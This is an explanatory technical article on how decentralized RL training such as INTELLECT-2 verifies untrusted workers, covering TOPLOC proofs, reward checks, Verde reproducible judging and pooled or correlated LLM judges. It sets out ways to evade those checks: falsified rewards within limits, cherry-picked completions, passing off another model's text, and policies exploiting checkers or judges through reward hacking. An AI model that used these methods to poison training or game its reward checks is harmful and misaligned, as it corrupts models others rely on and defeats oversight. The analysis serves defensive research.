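When every machine on a network runs the same model, the network can try to verify that this model wrote the training text. Prime Intellect, which provides software and computing power for AI training, did this in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines wrote the completions, and trusted machines checked them before using them for training. But the volunteers' machines also computed the rewards, which the trusted machines checked much less thoroughly.

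### From worker to trainer

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) divided the work among three kinds of machine. Workers, which anyone could contribute, generated completions. Validators checked the completions, and a training cluster updated the model with GRPO. Prime Intellect treated only the workers as untrusted, although they did about four and a half times as much computation as the training cluster.

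Each step needed 4,096 completions, 16 for each of 256 prompts. They reached the training cluster as follows:

1. A worker asks a server which training step needs completions and downloads the model's weights. It compares the file's checksum with the one the training cluster published, because a worker that uses a damaged copy risks a penalty.
2. The worker generates completions, along with a proof of how it computed them.
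3. It computes the rewards, which for programming tasks means running the generated programs in a sandbox.
4. It uploads the results as a file, and an entry on a blockchain alerts the validators.
5. The validators accept or reject the file.
6. The training cluster reads the accepted files, updates the model and sends out the new weights.

Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, also lists computing the rewards among the workers' tasks. Sending the weights took 14 minutes on average, so workers used a version of the model that was at least two steps old. In tests with a much smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not slow the rise in reward.

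### What a TOPLOC proof contains

The proof comes from TOPLOC, a method that tests whether a worker ran the right model on the right prompt. Before a language model chooses a token, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the final hidden state, and uses them to calculate the next token's probabilities. A model with different weights produces different numbers.

A worker could prove its work by storing all these numbers, but that would take about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens from a model with 8 billion weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from one hidden state in every 32 tokens, and encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes. Large values are also more reliable for comparison, because honest workers' graphics cards round numbers slightly differently and this mostly affects values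 close to zero.

The validator can check text up to 100 times faster than the worker can generate it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. To write 1,000 tokens, the worker has to run the model about 1,000 times in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. The validator already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass.

The validator then compares its own values with those in the proof. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the proof if, among the values whose exponents agree, the mantissas have a mean difference above 10 units or a median difference above 8.

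Ong and colleagues tested this on several models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They varied the graphics cards and software to measure how much honest results differ, then changed the model or secretly added an instruction to the prompt.

| What differed between worker and validator | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Graphics cards or software only | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
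| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC accepted all the honest work and rejected all the altered work. It also detected workers that calculated with 16-bit numbers instead of the required 32-bit ones. Ong and colleagues chose the limits using errors from some of these same tests, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a wide margin. They expect more trouble with 8-bit numbers, small changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning of the model.

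TOPLOC also has a more basic gap. A worker can generate the text with a small model, then run the correct model over the finished text once, as a validator would. The hidden states then come from the correct model, so the proof passes. The same method should work for text that a person wrote.

### Checks on the text and the prompts

INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how probable the chosen tokens were under the correct model. When a model samples its own text, most chosen tokens have a probability near 1. If another model wrote the text, a second cluster of probabilities appears near 0. This test resembles the token-probability defence that Blagoev and colleagues used against poisoned completions, but it uses the overall distribution instead of checking each token separately. A six-word slogan in an answer of 6,000 tokens would hardly change that distribution. Jaghouar and colleagues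 do not give the test's threshold or report trying it on such insertions.

A worker could also save computation by cutting answers short. Validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with an end marker that had a probability above 0.1 under the model. An honest worker could occasionally fail this test, because random sampling sometimes picks an end marker with a lower probability.

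To stop workers from choosing easy prompts, the software picked the prompts with a random number generator. Its starting value, or seed, was

seed = node address × step + number of files already submitted in this step

The validator could repeat the draw to check whether the worker had used the right prompts. Withholding a file did not help a worker get different prompts, because the seed changed only after a submission or at the next step.

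The seed determined the prompts but, as far as Jaghouar and colleagues describe it, not the random choice of tokens. A worker with spare computing power could answer a prompt hundreds of times and submit only the 16 answers that showed some behaviour it wanted to spread. The correct model would have written every submitted answer, so all the proofs would be valid.

A worker whose file was rejected was evicted from the network and "slashed", which on a blockchain usually means losing part of a deposit, though Jaghouar and colleagues do not specify the amount. Validators checked only random parts of the submitted data, which normally took less than a minute. Workers did not know which parts would be checked, so repeated cheating was risky. For example, if validators checked a tenth of a worker's files, someone who cheated in 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting caught, provided that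 the checks could detect that kind of cheating.

### A false reward within the limits

The published checks would catch few false rewards. Validators confirmed that the file had the right format and that reported numbers, including rewards and advantages, lay within set limits. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe validators comparing answers with the reference answers or running programs again. A reward of 1,000 would fail the check on limits, but a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would pass it.

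Suppose a worker's 16 completions for one prompt are all wrong and all have the requested length. With honest rewards, the group has no effect on the model. If the worker changes one reward from 0 to 1, that completion gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each. The completion's proof is still valid because the model did write it.

The worker could also falsify the advantages directly. An honest group's advantages add up to zero, which would be easy to test, but Jaghouar and colleagues mention only the limits.

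An attacker who can falsify rewards can strengthen one of the model's existing habits, such as recommending a particular software library, without inserting any text. If the model does this in 1% of its completions, a worker that supplies 5% of the completions in each training step would have about two examples to reward per step, and more if it generated extra answers and selected from them. Because INTELLECT-2 trained only one model, any damage would affect everyone who used it.

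A worker might also report false rewards out of laziness, since skipping the unit tests saves time.

### The rewards and the training results

Most of the rewards would have been easy to recompute. The training set contained about 259,000 mathematics problems, scored by answer matching, and 26,000 programming tasks, scored by unit tests. Each task reward was 1 or 0. A program had to pass every test to earn a 1, because Jaghouar and colleagues wanted to discourage tricks such as memorising public tests.

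A further term was meant to let users decide how long the model thinks. Each prompt included a target length, from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in the main run, and the reward was

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

Missing the target length by 2,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.6. A miss of about 3,300 tokens cancelled the whole reward for a correct answer, so a correct answer that missed by more could score lower than a wrong answer of the right length. A validator could have checked the length penalty just by counting tokens.

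Prime Intellect ran the experiments over two weeks. The task reward rose significantly, but the length penalty fell slowly and the model did not learn to follow its length targets closely. The rise in task reward is weak evidence that the model improved, because the workers reported the rewards themselves. Benchmarks provide a separate test, and the table uses them to compare INTELLECT-2 with QwQ-32B, the model its training started from.

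| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The rewards were evidently not bad enough to ruin the model, but the gains are too small to show much more than that, especially without margins of error. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the modest gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

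The run also gives little evidence of how well the checks withstand an attack. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, but do not report how many files the validators rejected, how many workers they evicted, or whether anyone tried to cheat.

### Compared with scoring on every node

Local evaluation prevents the false rewards that INTELLECT-2 left open, but it does not show who wrote the text.

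| Manipulation | INTELLECT-2's published checks | Each node scores with trusted reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| A sender reports a false reward | detected only outside the limits | has no effect |
| A sender submits text the model did not write | harder, but short insertions may pass | earns the full reward if the final answer is right |
| A sender chooses favourable prompts | detected from the seed | possible if senders choose their own prompts |
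| The model learns to exploit the checker | not detected | not detected if all nodes use the same checker |

Prime Intellect could have combined the two approaches by rescoring the completions on its own machines. Matching a mathematics answer takes far less computation than running a 32-billion-parameter model over the text, which the validators already did for the completions they checked. If the software drew tasks evenly from the training set, rescoring would have meant running only about 370 programs per step. Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain why they did not do this.

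Rescoring would still not help when the checker itself is wrong. If a faulty program passes all its unit tests, the proof is valid, the prompt is correct and the rule gives it a reward of 1. A model could therefore exploit a weakness in the tests for the whole run without failing any of these checks. The length term does not prevent this, since a model can write a useless answer of exactly the requested length.

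### How Prime Intellect trained later models

Prime Intellect's next large project with contributors' machines produced a dataset of four million examples of model reasoning. More than 1,250 graphics cards joined within three days, according to the company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025).

The company trained its next INTELLECT model, which has 106 billion weights, on a single cluster of 512 data-centre GPUs (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The paper mentions neither volunteer workers nor TOPLOC. A central program collects the completions and their scores, and the company runs generated code in its own sandboxes, more than 4,000 at a time. If a sandbox fails, the software leaves the completion out of training instead of treating it as wrong.

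Because one company controlled the machines, the remaining difficulty was the evaluator's accuracy. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based mathematics checker, Math-Verify, rejected a noticeable share of correct answers. They added a frozen judge with 7 billion weights to re-examine every rejected answer, much as Huang and colleagues had done. The policy could learn to exploit cases where this judge accepts wrong answers, and they report no false-positive rate for it. They also did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so if the only accepted answer in a group of 16 is wrong, it gets an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87.

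Prime Intellect appears to no longer use the 2025 design. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes the company as operating a cloud platform for customising models. In *Own Your Intelligence*, Prime Intellect offers on-demand GPUs and dedicated clusters, and gives an example of GRPO training on 128 GPUs. Gensyn launched CodeZero after INTELLECT-2, but CodeZero's nodes trained separate small models. Other groups may since have trained large models with rewards from untrusted machines.

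Central control has not solved reward hacking. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect calls detecting and reducing it a key challenge in scaling up reinforcement learning, and argues that better reward functions are only part of the answer because whether a model finds an exploit also depends on how training unfolds.

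## Reproducible judging and scores pooled from several evaluators

INTELLECT-2's trusted machines could have checked the workers' rewards by recomputing them, because matching an answer gives the same result on every computer. But when the judge is a frozen language model, two honest machines can get opposite verdicts on the same completion, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone lied. One remedy is to make the judge's calculations exactly repeatable. Another is to combine the scores of several evaluators, so that no single one decides the reward.

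### Why one judge can give two verdicts

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format that can store 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

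A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the software chooses a split that suits the card. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, searched for the fastest method on three kinds of NVIDIA card and found the same one on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. The order of addition can also change on a single card. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and that the batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which considers varying batch sizes the main reason online models give inconsistent answers.

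The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Everything the model writes after that token can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the differences between runs. In BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, it was 1.71 points. Both figures fell to practically zero with 32-bit numbers. The scores of a judge that writes out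 its reasoning therefore probably vary more across configurations than those of a judge that only answers yes or no.

Nodes also need identical prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard template inserts the current date. In experiments that ran past midnight, this alone made the outputs differ on up to 37.6% of prompts.

### How Verde settles a dispute

Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* argues against using commercial models as judges because their owners can change them without notice and outsiders cannot reproduce their verdicts. To avoid these problems, Gensyn's Judge system runs an openly available model on software that gives identical results on different devices, and uses a protocol named Verde to settle disputes.

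Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe the protocol mainly for training, but it also works for running a finished model. A client gives the same job to two or more providers it does not trust. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. For a judge's verdict, the steps would be:

1. The network fixes the judge's weights, prompt, sampling settings and random seed. It publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
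2. Each provider runs the judge and commits to its result with another hash.
3. If the results differ, the providers send hashes of their intermediate states. The referee compares these to find the first step, here the writing of one token, at which the two runs diverge.
4. Within that step, the providers send hashes for each operator, meaning a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first one that differs.
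5. The referee checks that operator. If the providers used different operations, it consults the agreed model. If they used different inputs, it traces where the inputs came from. If only the outputs differ, it repeats the operation itself.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The correct result wins if at least one provider is honest. But if all providers return the same false verdict, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The providers must therefore be unlikely to collude, which is hard to ensure on a network where one person can run many nodes.

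TOPLOC, which INTELLECT-2 used, allows small numerical differences between providers. Verde works only if honest providers get exactly the same numbers, because its referee treats any difference as an error. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same fixed order on every GPU. It still calculates different entries of a matrix in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another.

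### What exact repetition costs

Fixing the order leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. Arun and colleagues measured the overhead compared with ordinary software on the same card:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
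| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The only overhead for a frozen judge is that of running the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, two providers would need about four times the computation of one ordinary run, before any dispute. Cryptographic proofs of the same work would take at least 10,000 times the computation of the work itself.

The comparison uses 32-bit numbers on both sides. Networks usually run models with 16-bit numbers, which need half the memory, so switching would add more overhead than the comparison shows. The tested version also worked only on a single GPU. A judge with 72 billion weights would need about 288 GB for its weights alone, far more memory than the largest card in the tests has.

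Newer software may make reproducible judging faster. Cooper and colleagues keep the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits only during the calculation. Their matrix multiplications gave identical results on all three cards, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method for making outputs more consistent. The guarantee of identical results does not cover other parts of the model, such as attention.

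*EigenAI* (2026) avoids differences between GPUs by requiring a single GPU architecture. Anyone can request a rerun during a set period, and its output must match the original byte for byte. The hardware requirement is practical for a company's servers but would exclude many volunteers' home computers.

### A faithful judge keeps its errors

Gensyn has also packaged RepOps in a tool that issues each output with a receipt recording the model, prompt, settings and result. Another person can check the receipt for tampering or rerun the job. Ortega, Decker and Boneville warn in *Introducing REE* that a receipt does not show whether the model is correct.

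Suppose two Verde providers honestly rerun the judge from Zhao and colleagues' experiment on one of the "Thought Process:" answers it accepted. Both would return YES, and the policy would get its reward. If one provider noticed that the answer was empty and reported NO instead, the referee would rule against that provider, because the agreed model did output YES.

Exactly reproducible judging can help an attacker who tests completions on a private copy of the judge, because the tests then predict the reward perfectly. The network could make prediction harder by having the judge sample its output with a random seed chosen after the completions arrive, but a text that the judge accepts under nearly every seed would still pass.

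Gensyn first used Judge to run a game rather than to reward training. Models from RL Swarm bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence gradually appears, and correct bets pay more if placed early. Judge then decides which answer won. Gensyn's announcement gives no error rate for these decisions.

### Paying for answers with pooled scores

Scores can be pooled from evaluators that run different models and produce different numbers. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, using a simulated network that sells answers. Some nodes write answers, others score them from 0 to 10, and the combined score helps determine what the writer earns. The study is about payment, and no model trains on the scores.

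The researchers had five language models answer 200 questions about given passages and summarise 200 news articles. Five small evaluator models then scored all 2,000 answers by measuring how similar they were to reference answers, so these evaluators are not LLM judges of the kind discussed earlier. In each of 5,000 simulated rounds, the software picked one answer and usually three evaluators.

Malicious evaluators had four strategies: adding random noise to their scores, raising every score, lowering every score, or occasionally making a large change in a random direction. They could not alter the answers or the rule for combining scores. Tian and colleagues compared four such rules:

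- **Mean.** Scores of 8, 7 and 0 give 5, so one extreme score has a large effect.
- **Median.** The same scores give 7, the middle value.
- **Trimmed mean.** The rule drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three evaluators only the middle score remains, so the result equals the median.
- **Trust-weighted mean.** Evaluators whose scores stay close to the combined score gain influence over time.

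Even without attackers, the median score reflected answer quality better than the mean did. Quality was measured separately, by word overlap with the reference answer. When all five evaluators scored every answer, the correlation with this measure was 0.581 for the mean, 0.725 for the trimmed mean and 0.748 for the median, close to the best single evaluator's 0.754. One evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.487, and the median limited its influence.

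### How the averages held up under attack

With 80% of the evaluators malicious, average payments to the writers changed as follows:

| Attack | Mean | Median and trimmed mean | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

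The small changes under the first two attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because random increases and decreases cancel out over thousands of payments. Individual answers could still get badly wrong scores. Under the other two attacks, the median did slightly worse than the mean. Four of the five evaluators were malicious, so any sample of three contained at least two malicious evaluators, enough to control the median. The mean gave some weight to the honest evaluator whenever the sample included it.

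A simple count shows how quickly this protection disappears as the malicious share grows:

| Malicious evaluators out of 5 | Chance that they are a majority of 3 drawn at random | Majority if all 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20%) | 0% | no |
| 2 (40%) | 30% | no |
| 3 (60%) | 70% | yes |
| 4 (80%) | 100% | yes |

Using more evaluators therefore makes the scores more reliable if most of the pool is honest, but less reliable if most of it is malicious. Tian and colleagues also varied the number of evaluators per answer from one to five. The writers' average payment stayed between 0.534 and 0.540, while the evaluators' average payment fell from 0.935 to 0.808 because they agreed with the combined score less often. These payments match those in the runs without attackers, so we can learn little from them about how well a larger sample resists manipulation.

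The trust weights made almost no difference. An evaluator gains trust whenever its score is within 5 points of the combined score. Honest evaluators differed from the combined score by only about 1 to 2 points on average, so most weights rose to the maximum. An evaluator that adds 3 points to every score would usually keep gaining trust too. Tian and colleagues recognise this problem, and also the circularity of letting evaluators help set the score used to measure their own reliability. They suggest occasionally adding tasks with more reliable answers to check against.

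In GRPO, raising every score in a group by the same amount increases payments but leaves the advantages unchanged, because the calculation subtracts the group's mean. An attacker who wanted to influence training would instead favour particular completions. Suppose four honest evaluators give all eight completions in a group a 5, and a fifth evaluator gives one of them a 10 and the others a 5. The favoured completion's mean score is 6, which gives it an advantage of 2.65. If the median were used instead of the mean to combine the evaluators' scores, all eight completions would still get a 5 and the group would have no effect on training.

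The median blocks this completely only if the honest scores agree. If they are 4.6, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.4 for each completion, the attacker can give one completion a 10 and the others a 0. The favoured completion gets a median of 5.1 and the rest get 4.9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap of 0.2 into the same advantage of 2.65. In groups where the completions differ in quality, a shift of this size would matter much less.

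### Five judges or five copies

Pooling can also correct honest mistakes, but only if the evaluators make different ones. Suppose each of five evaluators gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong when three, four or all five of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If five evaluators err independently, each in 10% of cases, their majority verdict is wrong in about 0.86% of cases. If the five are copies of one frozen judge and always give the same verdict, they all err together, and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases.

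The majority of five evaluators can be wrong more often than any one of them. If each is wrong 10% of the time, and exactly three err whenever any of them do, the majority is wrong in about 16.7% of cases.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct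 on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Two studies measured this for judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses.

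The table shows where real panels lie between independent judges and identical copies. In the last column, 0% means the majority was wrong as often as it would be if the judges' errors were independent, and 100% means it was wrong as often as its average member. The positions of Hossain and colleagues' panels are approximate because the error rate for independent judges is calculated from the judges' average accuracy.

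| Panel and task | Average judge wrong | Majority wrong if independent | Majority actually wrong | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges, sentence pairs | 32% | 6% | 28% | about 80% |
| Hossain: five small open judges, general preferences | 34% | 22% | 29.5% | about 60% |
| Hossain: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general preferences | 8% | 2% | 6.7% | about 80% |
| Hossain: the same three judges, safety preferences | 29% | 20% | 32% | over 100% |

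At positions of 60% to 80%, the majority of the five evaluators with 10% error rates would be wrong in about 6% to 8% of cases. The last row shows that a real majority can also do worse than its average member. Some of the errors in Kohli's study may be reasonable readings, because the human readers also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs.

Both studies also convert the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

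equivalent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli found an average of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and five worth about two. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method that recovered more on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

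Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining six leading commercial models with five small open ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on general preferences, compared with 93.3% for the three models alone.

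A low average correlation can also hide a weak group within a panel. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on pairs where judges prone to position bias already favoured the worse response. As they reversed more labels, the majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel appear more independent. They recommend testing a panel on about 100 examples with trusted answers before relying on it.

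None of these measurements involved a policy trained to fool the panel. Judges may differ more on particular tricks than on ordinary answers. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-7B often accepted "{", but xVerify-0.5B and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did, so a majority of the three would nearly always reject it. But a policy trained on their majority verdict could learn to write text that fools two of them.

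### What diversity costs

Judges that make different mistakes must sometimes disagree. Two judges with independent error rates of 10% give different verdicts on 18% of completions, compared with about 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. If each node used its own judge without pooling the verdicts, the nodes' models would diverge even if they started identical.

Requiring every judge to approve an answer would make cheating harder but would also reject more good answers. The 14-billion-parameter judge that Blagoev and colleagues used accepted about 75% of good answers. If three judges had that acceptance rate and made independent errors, all three would accept only about 42% of good answers.

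Panels also need more computation. In Blagoev and colleagues' example of four nodes, each node receives 288 completions per iteration, so a node that runs five judges on all of them makes 1,440 judgments. The nodes could share this work by each running one judge and publishing its scores, but then they would again have to trust scores that other nodes report.

Verde could check a published score by having another provider rerun the same judge. It cannot check one judge against a different one, because their calculations differ from the start even when both nodes are honest. A node that lies about its verdict could therefore pass the lie off as an honest disagreement unless someone reruns its judge. Running each of five judges twice, with the overhead measured for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, would take about 20 times the computation of one ordinary judgment. Rerunning only a random tenth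 of the verdicts would reduce this to about 11 times.

Where a fixed rule can check the final answer, the network can apply the rule first and send the panel only the completions that pass. If a third pass, the panel makes 480 judgments instead of 1,440.
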